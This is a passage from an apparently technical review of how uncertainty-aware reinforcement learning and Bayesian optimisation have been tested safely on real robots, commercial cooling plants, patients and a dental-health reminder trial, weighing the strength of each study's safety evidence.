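Most engineers avoid training policies on the robot. They train a policy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and use domain randomisation, which varies properties such as mass, friction and motor strength at random so that the policy does not depend on their exact values. They then install the finished policy on the robot and leave it unchanged.

The method can be combined with a cost limit, but usually only the average over the simulated robots has to meet it, so a policy can pass even if it fails badly on some of them. The real robot may also differ from all the simulated ones.

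As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty for uncertainty about the simulator. At each step of training, their algorithm applies the same action in $n$ simulators with different settings and compares the next states they predict. The penalised cost is

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. SOOPER's penalty works in the same way, but uses the uncertainty of a learned model.

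SPiDR is Bayesian only in a limited sense. The range of simulator settings acts as a prior over the real robot's properties, but SPiDR does not use data from the robot to update it to a posterior. The penalty relies on the real robot behaving much like the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions may be similar but wrong.

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with ordinary domain randomisation in five trials on the race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. On both robots, the policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while the SPiDR policies stayed within it.

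On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward. The ordinary policy drove faster and often overshot the goal, so caution improved performance here.

The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its maximum or minimum angle. Extreme joint movements can make the legs collide, which may cause a fall or damage the hardware. The two methods lost a similar amount of performance between simulation and reality, so the benefit of SPiDR was in keeping the joints away from their limits. Repeating the experiment with a different learning algorithm, PPO, gave the same pattern.

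SPiDR's policies completed all their trials on the Go1 without falling. Policies from RAMU, an earlier method for coping with model error, followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. We can learn little from this comparison about the value of SPiDR's penalty, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with no variation, which As and colleagues suggest is the main reason it failed.

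### Would simpler precautions have been enough?

More variation in the simulator might not have kept the ordinary policies safe. In a simulated car task run by As and colleagues, domain randomisation still broke the limit after the range of throttle settings was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. In the same task, the training simulator left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, which the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit, so its penalty can help even when all the training simulators share an omission.

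Engineers could also train with a stricter limit and keep the difference as a safety margin. As and colleagues tried this on the real car with training limits of 7.5 and 0, which reduced the cost, but not by enough. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm found no policy that met the limit even in simulation, so the algorithm caused part of the failure. A fixed margin also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is largest where the simulators' predictions differ most.

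SPiDR's results depend on choosing a suitable weight $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend starting with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then testing the policy on the robot and lowering the weight step by step until the measured cost is close to the limit. On the race car, they tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and found that 45 was enough to meet the limit while the car still performed well.

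The paper calls the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that the policy trains without any data from the robot. That is accurate for each policy, but real trials guided the choice among them. The first trial is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, which engineers have to judge from what they know about the simulator. A weight that brings the cost close to the limit also leaves little room for later changes, such as worn tyres or a more slippery floor.

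### A walking robot trained from records

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a policy for ANYmal D, another four-legged robot, from recorded movements. An existing controller walked the robot around for about an hour, producing 180,000 recorded steps. Li and colleagues then used a neural network with five separate output layers to predict the robot's motion. The disagreement among the five predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate $u$, and the new policy trains inside the model with the reward

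$$\tilde r = r-\lambda u.$$

This discourages the policy from entering situations that the model cannot predict, but it sets no limit on falls or collisions. The reward itself penalizes knee contact and body tilt.

The robot's behavior depended heavily on $\lambda$ when Li and colleagues tested the method on data from an expert walking policy. A weight of 1 worked well. A weight of 0.5 or less gave too little caution. The policies earned high rewards in the learned model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With a weight of 2 or more, the robot was safe mainly because it often stood still or made small, useless movements.

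The evidence for the policy trained on the real recordings is a video of the robot walking. Li and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran or how often the robot fell. They say that real data alone were not enough for fully stable training, partly because the recordings did not show when the robot's feet and knees touched the ground. They recommend adding simulated data that include these contacts, which would bring back some of the dependence on a simulator that the method was meant to remove.

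The recordings contained no falls or collisions, so the model could learn what normal walking looks like but not what happens in a fall. The penalty can still keep the robot close to normal walking, as long as the five predictions disagree when the robot starts to lose its balance.

A simple rule and a controller that could already walk kept the robot safe while it collected the data, without any use of uncertainty estimates. The software drew a random speed command, predicted where the robot would end up, and drew another command if that point lay outside a rectangular area. After several failed attempts, it sent the robot back towards the centre.

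### Eleven minutes on one wheel

The Mini Wheelbot is a small robot that rolls on one wheel and uses another to balance. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) taught it to race around a track using Infoprop, the method that stops simulated trajectories when the model's predictions become too uncertain. The result is impressive, but it is more about performance than safety.

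Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot by joystick through an existing controller. The robot then alternated between driving with its current policy and learning from the new data on a computing cluster. It completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience, drove several laps in a row after seven to eight minutes, and reached its best performance after 11 minutes.

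| | Existing controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The existing controller was a neural network approximation of model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions. It was not designed for racing, and a person was steering it, so the threefold difference in speed does not show that learning beats a predictive controller built for racing. The result also comes from a single training run.

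Subhasish and colleagues used the reward to penalise crashes and departures from the track, but they did not set a separate limit on them or report how many occurred. The learned policy takes fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way. This is a clever solution for a small robot on an empty track, but many safety limits for a larger vehicle would forbid it.

Crashes matter less for the Mini Wheelbot than for most robots. According to *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), it is rugged and can stand up again from any position, so an experiment can continue without anyone resetting the robot. Infoprop probably helped it learn quickly, but the experiment had no comparison run without Infoprop.

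### Earlier race cars, and drones in simulation

Before these experiments, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger had raced small remote-controlled cars using a cautious form of model predictive control with Gaussian processes, which they published in 2019. A Gaussian process corrects the errors of a physical model, and its uncertainty determines how much extra distance the planned path keeps from the edge of the track. Where data have made the model more certain, the car can drive closer to the edge.

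This approach can limit the risk at each point along the path, whereas SOOPER and SBSRL limit the expected total cost of a run. However, Vignola and colleagues point out that predictive controllers need considerable computation because they solve an optimisation problem at every step. SOOPER and SBSRL do most of their computation between drives. Wendl and colleagues note that methods of this kind do not guarantee that the car eventually learns the best safe behaviour.

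For drones, the evidence described so far on whole learned policies comes from simulation. UPSi protected a simulated drone from breaking its limits, and Dyna-SAuR was tested on a simulated cart and a simulated two-legged walker. Berkenkamp and colleagues flew a real quadrotor, but they tuned a few controller settings rather than a whole policy. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that predictive safety filters have worked on hardware, but typically without the neural ensembles that their own filters use.

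The race car is also very different from a road vehicle. It drives alone in a small arena, and its cost limit allows it to bump into things.

### How do these methods compare with a varied simulator?

Frauenknecht and colleagues argue for learning a model from the robot's own data instead of using a simulator. A fast and accurate simulator takes a lot of work to build, and contact between surfaces is especially hard to simulate. Engineers also have to decide how much to vary the simulator's settings. Too little variation produces policies that fail on the robot, and too much makes them overly cautious. The randomness in a learned model comes from measurements of the real robot, and the model improves as data come in.

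However, a robot has to collect those data, and it may fall or crash while doing so. A policy trained in a simulator can make its worst mistakes there, before it controls a real robot. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that prominent successes in drone racing and legged walking came from training in varied simulators, so the conventional approach has a strong record on performance.

The table shows which studies compared the two approaches on a real robot, and which tested the effect of removing the uncertainty term.

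| Method and robot | Safety result on the robot | Comparison with a simulator-trained policy | Test without the uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER, race car | Cost within the limit | Only with its own cautious starting policy | In simulation only |
| SBSRL, race car | Cost within the limit | None | Higher costs on the real car |
| SPiDR, race car and Go1 | Cost within the limit | Domain randomisation broke the limit on both | The same test, since $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary domain randomisation |
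| Robotic world model, ANYmal D | Video only | Performance only | No counts of falls or collisions on the robot |
| Infoprop, Mini Wheelbot | No count of crashes | None | None |

According to ETH Zurich's project page for RWM-U, a later version of the robotic world model, RWM-U performs comparably on hardware to strong policies trained in a simulator, and better once the training data include a modest amount of real experience. These results measure performance, so they don't show which approach is safer.

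SPiDR provides the clearest safety comparison. Because it compares two ways of using a simulator, it supports adding an uncertainty penalty to domain randomisation but gives no evidence for replacing the simulator with learning on the robot. None of the five studies measures whether a policy that keeps learning on the robot causes less harm than a well-tuned, fixed policy trained in a varied simulator.

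The two approaches also work well together. SOOPER's first race-car experiment took its fallback policy from a simulator and improved on it with real data. SPiDR could supply that fallback policy, as it did in Wendl and colleagues' simulated tests. Combining the approaches seems more promising than choosing one, because the simulator provides a cautious starting point and real driving shows where that caution is unnecessary.

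### Favourable laboratory conditions

The race-car experiments are short drives that each start from roughly the same point. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this requires manual resets, which are hard to arrange in practice. A delivery robot that gets into a difficult position on the street has to get out of it, and everything it does there affects what happens next. Wendl and colleagues also name learning without resets as an open problem.

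External tracking makes the car's task easier too. The motion-capture system measures the car's position directly, while a robot outdoors would have to estimate it from its own sensors. The two walking robots and the Mini Wheelbot depend less on such equipment. The Go1's joint limits use its built-in sensors, ANYmal D combines leg measurements with a laser scanner to estimate its position, and the Mini Wheelbot estimates its own motion, but its software had the track layout in advance.

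Conditions changed little during the tests. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to control signals that ranged from −1 to 1, and SOOPER still met its limits. This result is encouraging for noisy motors, but a flat tyre or a heavier load would shift the car's behaviour in one direction rather than add random noise.

In all five studies, the researchers tested their own methods. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich is an author of four of the studies, and the fifth comes from the Aachen group that developed Infoprop. The results can still be correct, and some of the papers provide code or videos that others can check. But the researchers knew their algorithms well and could choose suitable tasks, settings and starting data. An outside team with a different robot might find the methods harder to use.

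The designers also specified every hazard in advance, writing the costs around known unsafe joint angles and tyre positions. In the SPiDR experiment, the car's measurements cover only its own motion, because the goal and obstacles are fixed. If someone moved a tyre into the car's path, the policy would choose the same actions, and a penalty based on uncertainty about the car's motion would give no warning.

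## What happened when such a policy ran commercial cooling plants?

A cooling plant can test a learned policy for longer than a race car can, because it runs day and night while the weather, cooling demand and equipment change. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that took direct control of the cooling in several Google data centres.

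Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperatures. Among the combinations that met a list of safety limits, the system chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It also estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Gamble and Gao do not explain how it calculated this confidence or what threshold it used.

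Estimating uncertainty was one of eight safety mechanisms. The software checked each chosen action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's own control system checked it again before carrying it out. Google monitored the system continuously, and any violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state. The remaining mechanisms were smooth handovers, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, a backup controller with fixed rules, and a human override. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which limited the savings.

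Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%. This figure compares the plants with their own past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of it. Gamble and Gao describe the operation as safe but give no count of violations. An earlier Google system only made recommendations, which staff carried out by hand. Its reported 40% cut in cooling energy drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

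It is also unclear whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller was more than predictive control. Gamble and Gao's description fits either method. The best evidence for reinforcement learning is in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later controller, BCOOLER, and calls its core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat does count BCOOLER, but the two methods are hard to distinguish here because BCOOLER also works by predicting the results of candidate actions, and it looks only 15 minutes ahead.

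### How BCOOLER chose its settings

DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building management systems, tested BCOOLER on plants that cool large buildings with cold water. Chillers cool the water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A rule-based controller normally decides which machines run and gives them setpoints, the values they should hold, such as a water temperature of 45°F (7°C). BCOOLER took over most of these decisions.

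It used an ensemble of ten neural networks. Each network received 50 measurements and 12 proposed settings. It predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and, for each of 24 sensor limits, the most extreme value that the sensor would reach in that time. Every five minutes, the controller went through these steps:

1. Generate up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the fixed limits on actions.
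2. For each combination, calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten networks' predictions.
3. Remove every combination that might break a sensor limit $u$, keeping only those with $\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le u$ for every limit.
4. In 95% of cases, choose the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy use.
5. In the other 5%, explore by drawing a combination at random, with higher probability for a lower $\mu_E-\alpha\sigma_E$.

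Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. They retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F, and the networks make the following predictions for four candidates.

| Candidate | Peak water temperature | Temperature plus margin | Power use | Score when exploiting | Score when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.5 ± 0.3°F | 43.8°F | 500 ± 5 kW | 505 | 495 |
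| B | 44.2 ± 0.4°F | 44.6°F | 480 ± 10 kW | 490 | 470 |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.6°F | 44.6°F | 485 ± 40 kW | 525 | 445 |
| D | 44.5 ± 0.8°F | 45.3°F | 450 ± 15 kW | Removed | Removed |

A controller that used only the means would choose D, which has the lowest predicted power use and a predicted temperature within the limit. BCOOLER removes D because its temperature is too uncertain. It normally chooses B. When it explores, it is most likely to choose C, because the networks disagree most about C's power use and C might use the least. C must pass the same temperature filter as the others, so exploring risks using more power but does not relax the caution about the temperature limit. At one decision every five minutes, BCOOLER would explore about 14 times a day.

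The margin is thin. Even if the networks' disagreement were a calibrated Gaussian, an action at the edge of the filter would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit. The networks also output no variance, so the margin covers their disagreement but not random changes in the weather or in demand. If that randomness had the same standard deviation as the disagreement, the chance would rise to 24%. A search through 100,000 candidates also tends to pick those whose predicted risk is too low.

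Luo and colleagues could accept a thin margin because the plants tolerated small violations of the sensor limits. They had considered subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward, but found it very hard to get suitable penalty values from the people who ran the buildings.

### Two three-month tests

One test took place at a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and compared the controllers only within each group. This design is much stronger than Google's comparison with past performance.

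BCOOLER cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers before the tests, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low demand. At high demand, the machines ran close to full capacity, which left fewer choices. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, so that the chillers used less power.

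BCOOLER and the rule-based controller had similar safety records. At one of the sites, for which Luo and colleagues show results for each limit, both met the sensor limits most of the time, at comparable rates. Both broke some limits that the team had set too tightly and later corrected with Trane. The energy savings therefore do not seem to have come from breaking more limits, but BCOOLER did not make the plant noticeably safer either. Rawat describes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

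### Which safeguard deserves the credit?

The uncertainty margin was only one of several protections.

| Safeguard | How it worked | Did it use the uncertainty estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 limits on actions | BCOOLER considered only settings that met all of them | No |
| 24 sensor limits | BCOOLER removed settings whose predicted readings, plus a margin, went over a limit | Yes |
| Rules for the number of chillers | Hand-written rules decided how many chillers ran | No |
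| Checks in the building's control system | The system could change an action before it reached the equipment | No |
| Automatic return to the old controller | This happened if a violation was too large or if BCOOLER produced no action | Only when the filter removed every candidate |
| Manual switch-off | The research team or the building system's provider could stop BCOOLER at any time | No |

Luo and colleagues used engineering knowledge and past data to write the rules for turning chillers on and off, a decision that the networks were badly suited to make. To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the controller therefore had to know whether the others could cope for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

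The researchers ran no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to measure its effect. To measure the margin's effect, they would have needed to run BCOOLER with $\alpha=0$ for long enough to cover different weather and demand, but the experiments were too short. If three controllers had taken turns over 90 days, each would have had only 30 days.

An engineer cannot tell from the low rate of violations alone whether the uncertainty margin prevented any, because other safeguards may stop the same mistakes. Suppose a controller without any protection would take 100 dangerous actions, and that the margin and the building's checks would each stop 90 of them. If the two work independently, one action gets through, and removing the margin would raise that to ten. If both stop the same 90, ten get through with or without the margin.

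Engineers could partly answer this from the logs by counting how often the margin changed the chosen action, as it did from D to B in the example above. If this rarely happened, the margin could not have mattered much. The paper gives no such count. Even a high count would not show that the rejected actions were dangerous, since nobody tried them. SBSRL's race-car experiment was far smaller but gives more direct evidence on this point, because it compared versions with and without pessimism. Google's 2018 system has the same problem with eight mechanisms, and even less published data.

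### Records in which the settings hardly change

At first, Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the rule-based controllers. These controllers always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings never changed. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and other measurements, without using the settings. Their predictions were accurate on the recorded data but useless for choosing between settings.

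An ensemble may fail to reveal this fault, because all ten networks can share it. The standard deviation of their predictions then stays small, even for setpoints that nobody has tried, so the filter accepts those setpoints.

The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking how the predictions responded. For example, they might move a chiller setpoint half a degree from 42°F and compare the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. They also checked whether the networks had learned that, in mild weather, running two chillers used more energy than running one when demand was low, and less when demand was high. The team collected a few dozen relationships like these, and a new model's combined score on them became the main criterion for deploying it.

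To improve this score, they cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs it needed. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which they accepted because the networks now responded correctly to the settings.

Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation. The rule-based controllers had produced about ten times as many records, but BCOOLER's data covered a much wider range of actions. The exploration bonus may therefore have helped safety indirectly, by producing data from which the networks could learn what the settings do.

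### Sensors that drift

Temperature sensors in a plant gradually lose their calibration, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues recorded one such jump. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up, and cleaning restores it at once. The software that carried out BCOOLER's commands also changed several times during the tests.

BCOOLER sometimes benefited from a badly calibrated sensor. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. Setting the chiller to 45°F therefore produced a reading of 43°F in the pipe, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit.

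The same lesson could cause a violation later. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight to match the one on the pipe, a 47°F setting would produce a 47°F reading in the pipe, 2°F over the limit. All ten networks would have learned the old relationship, so they would probably agree on 45°F, and the safety margin would be small. Daily retraining would help slowly, because one day produces about 290 samples, around 3% of a month's data. Until the networks learned the new relationship, the plant would depend on its other safeguards, such as the automatic return to the old controller, which acts only after a large enough violation.

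Other sensor faults were easier to detect, such as sensors that got stuck on one value, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these faults and filled short gaps with earlier readings. The team found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the plant had returned to the old controller.

Changing conditions have also caused problems for systems other than BCOOLER. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites field observations of control that got worse as conditions changed. It also notes that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy a plant actually saves.

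### A data centre that did without uncertainty estimates

The most thoroughly reported recent deployment, in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), took a different approach to caution. The researchers trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The rooms hosted a large video-sharing website. The policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units every five minutes.

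For each recorded state $s$ and action $a$, training maximises

$$\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2-\ell(s,\pi(s)).$$

$Q$ is the predicted long-term reward, which includes penalties for high temperatures, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The middle term keeps the policy close to what the old controllers did. The last term comes from physics. One network predicts how the room changes over a step and another predicts the same change in reverse, so the two predictions should cancel out. The penalty $\ell$ grows when they do not. This may work somewhat like disagreement in an ensemble, because a mismatch can indicate that the model predicts an action's effects poorly. But $\ell$ is not a probability estimate, and the method uses no posterior or ensemble.

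The data centre's operator first let the researchers control only four of the cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. To smooth the commands, the software averaged the policy's last five outputs. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the safety limits. The cooling units' energy use fell by 14–21% relative to the servers' energy use. This was a reduction of roughly 4 to 8 kilowatts per room, while the servers in each room used around 600.

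The lack of violations does not show that the policy was safer than the conventional controllers. In one comparison, the policy ran four units for two weeks, and the conventional controllers ran them for the next two weeks. The air supplied to the servers stayed below the 25°C limit in both periods.

The operator did not allow riskier comparisons, so the researchers built a test room with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22°C. They tested each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their policy never broke the limit. Conservative Q-learning, which assigns low values to actions that are rare in the records, was one of the methods that performed poorly on safety. It used less energy but let the air get too warm. Assigning low values to unfamiliar actions is evidently not enough if the algorithm can still trade overheating against energy savings.

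In the test room, Zhan and colleagues could also remove the physics term, which made energy efficiency much worse. BCOOLER lacks this kind of evidence, although the result concerns efficiency rather than safety.

### Other buildings and industrial plants

Policies trained on records have also run in heavier industry. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *DeepThermal* that their system improved combustion efficiency in four large coal-fired power plants in China. The system learned a simulator from each plant's records, then trained the policy on real data and filtered simulated data. The filter, like Infoprop's stopping rules, guards against model exploitation.

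Recent projects in buildings mostly describe simpler protection. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods in an occupied house and reports that safety came from bounded actions, a ban on thermostat settings below 17°C and a starting policy that imitated the old controller. The ban would have worked however poor the policy was, but it restricts only what the policy can request, so the house could still get colder than 17°C if the heating broke down.

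*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for chilled-water valves that learns on a device inside the building. It chooses valve positions every five minutes and retrains every night. A fixed safety envelope limits its actions, and training keeps the policy close to past behaviour. The design also corrects the learner's predicted values, which is different from estimating how uncertain those values are.

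The clearest use of uncertainty in a building comes from a simulation. In *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, Ding, An and colleagues (2024) model a building with a Gaussian process. Their controller, CLUE, simulates many sequences of heating and cooling settings, discards those whose first action is too uncertain, and ranks the rest partly by uncertainty. If it discards them all, a default controller takes over. The researchers chose the threshold for discarding sequences by comparing the model's uncertainty estimates with its actual errors on past data. Gamble and Gao do not mention such a check for Google's system.

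In a simulated five-zone office, CLUE had on average 12% fewer comfort violations than earlier methods that learn a model, with similar energy use. It first learned suitable kernel settings from other buildings, so it needed only seven days of data from the office itself, compared with 183 for an earlier ensemble method. A simulated office has no drifting sensors or changing software, so this experiment did not test CLUE on the problems that Luo and colleagues met.

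Most research on reinforcement learning for buildings is still done in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies had reached a real building. Commercial announcements add little detail. In July 2026, NTT Data and Daikin began a trial of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* summarises the trial's purpose and the companies' plan to sell the product, but not what the controller does when a prediction is uncertain.

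*LC-Opt* (2025), which tests controllers for liquid-cooled computers in a simulation based on the Frontier supercomputer, describes a cautious way to collect better evidence. Its plan for real use includes a small physical test plant and then a "shadow mode", in which the controller receives live data and the software records its decisions without carrying them out. In this mode, engineers could run the controller with and without an uncertainty margin on the same data and count how often the two versions disagree, without any risk to the plant.

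## Have these methods been used safely on patients?

Like accelerator operators, doctors who treat paralysis with electrical stimulation have many settings to choose from. Each patient responds differently, and a bad setting can cause pain or set back rehabilitation. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) used StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt, to choose spinal-cord stimulation settings for a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs).

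### Spinal-cord stimulation in one patient

StageOpt works like SafeOpt but splits the search into two stages:

1. Expand the safe set. Among the settings that might enlarge it, try the one whose safety is most uncertain. Stop after a fixed number of trials, or once the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen tolerance.
2. Look for the best setting inside the safe set. Each time, try the one with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit, $\mu+\beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence bounds.

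SafeOpt's mixed search has to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about performance. This comparison has little meaning when safety is measured by a pain rating and performance by grip strength. Separate stages avoid the comparison and also let doctors ask only about comfort in the first stage.

The patient took part in 564 trials over 10 weeks, about eight a day. In each trial, a 32-channel electrode delivered one pattern of stimulation during a gripping exercise. To choose each pattern, the researchers used a version of StageOpt that learns from comparisons between treatments instead of absolute scores. They searched for the best frequency and amplitude separately, within a narrow range, which probably also helped keep the trials safe.

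StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns in 564 trials, though each trial could still have carried a small risk. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region by trial 300 to 400. After about 400 trials, its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. If the trials were evenly spaced, the first 400 took about seven of the ten weeks.

Sui and colleagues assumed that the patient's condition and responses would not change during the experiment. But a patient who practises gripping for ten weeks may get stronger, which would raise the later scores whichever pattern was used. The results show the physicians' best choice as a fixed level, and Sui and colleagues do not describe a final test that alternated between the two treatments. Changes in the patient could also make treatment less safe, because a pattern that was comfortable in the first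 week stays in the safe set even if it has since become painful.

### When the treatment effect is small

Many brain treatments have effects that are hard to detect in a single trial. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) used simulated patients to test how well Bayesian optimisation works despite this problem. Neuromodulation means changing the activity of the nervous system, here with electrical stimulation.

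Dastin-van Rijn and Widge measured effects with Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. In 42 studies of stimulation and drugs, the average d was 0.42, and about a third of the studies had values below 0.2. They included only statistically significant results, so typical effects are probably smaller.

The number of trials needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. To compare two settings that differ by 0.5 standard deviations, doctors need 32 trials of each before the difference reaches two standard errors. For a difference of 0.1, they need 800 of each.

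In the simulations, the algorithm adjusted the strength and duration of the pulses over 1,200 trials. For effect sizes above 0.3, every standard version found settings that achieved more than 80% of the best possible effect. The best version achieved 70% at an effect size of 0.2 and only 22% at 0.1.

One reason was that the algorithm spent too many trials at the edges of the allowed range. Settings at an edge have tested neighbours on only one side, so the Gaussian process's estimates stay more uncertain there, and an algorithm designed to test uncertain settings keeps returning to them. In a patient, one edge is a dose of zero, which does nothing. Another is the safety limit, and current slightly above it can trigger a seizure.

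Dastin-van Rijn and Widge gave the algorithm the true safety limit in advance, so these simulations did not test whether it could learn the limit safely. If a doctor had to estimate the limit from the patient's responses, the many trials close to it would be riskier.

They propose two remedies. The first is a kernel with zero variance at the edges of the range, so that the algorithm has nothing to learn there. The second is a change of coordinates that moves the curved safety limit onto an edge, where the new kernel applies. With both remedies, the best version achieved 70% of the possible effect even at an effect size of 0.1.

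The simulated patients suited these remedies because their benefit from treatment fell to zero at the safety limit, as the kernel assumes. If a real patient's best setting lies at an edge, the kernel prevents the method from finding it, as Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge. The kernel also makes the model certain of its prediction at the safety limit without data from there. That may be acceptable in a model of how well the treatment works, but it would be dangerous in a model used to decide which settings are safe.

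### From rats to people

In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (2025), Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues then tried the method on six rats with electrodes in the brain. The rats had to switch between two rules for finding food. The algorithm had five days and 775 trials per rat to find the current that gave the fastest responses.

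The currents the algorithm chose and the standard current of 300 microamperes shortened reaction times by about the same amount, at least 52 milliseconds. Neither significantly changed accuracy. The algorithm therefore did not improve on the standard setting, but the researchers had needed months of preliminary experiments to find that setting by hand.

A separate analysis, based on evenly spread currents, found that in most of the rats the current that gave the fastest responses also slightly lowered accuracy and made the rats slower to start the next trial. An algorithm that optimises a single measure can miss harm to another, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone crashed while its measured position error was improving. A fixed cap of 350 microamperes on the current, rather than a learned safety limit, protected the rats.

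Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues cite earlier work on patients with Parkinson's disease and a 2022 case report in which Bayesian optimisation tuned brain stimulation for one patient with pain after a stroke. They warn that experiments on people may need more time per setting, because the effect of the previous current can carry over. In the rats, a new current took effect within one trial.

### Learning when to send a reminder

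Researchers have tested Bayesian learning on more people in mobile health, where the worst action is usually an unwelcome phone message. Oralytics, for example, sends messages encouraging people at risk of dental disease to brush properly. The messages offer feedback on earlier brushing, educational information or the chance to win a gift for themselves or a charity, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*.

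*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The 79 participants each used an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt before their usual brushing time.

The algorithm predicts how much a prompt would increase a reward, which depends on the quality of brushing and the prompt's likely effect on later behaviour. Its inputs, $f(s)$, include the time of day, the person's brushing and prompts over the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The predicted gain is $f(s)^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ is a set of unknown weights. Every Sunday, the software updated the posterior over these weights with data from all participants.

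The algorithm is based on Thompson sampling, which in its basic form sends a prompt with probability

$$\pi=\Pr\big(f(s)^\top\beta>0\mid\text{data}\big),$$

the posterior probability that the prompt would help. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) adds a lower and an upper limit to this probability, set at 10% and 90% in the design simulations. The limits keep some randomness in every decision, so that researchers can later compare what happened with and without a prompt in similar situations.

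With those limits, the rule behaves very differently from a pessimistic rule that sends a prompt only if the predicted gain minus two standard deviations is positive.

| Predicted gain in reward | Probability that a prompt helps | Thompson sampling sends a prompt | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ± 4 | 69% | 69% of the time | No prompt |
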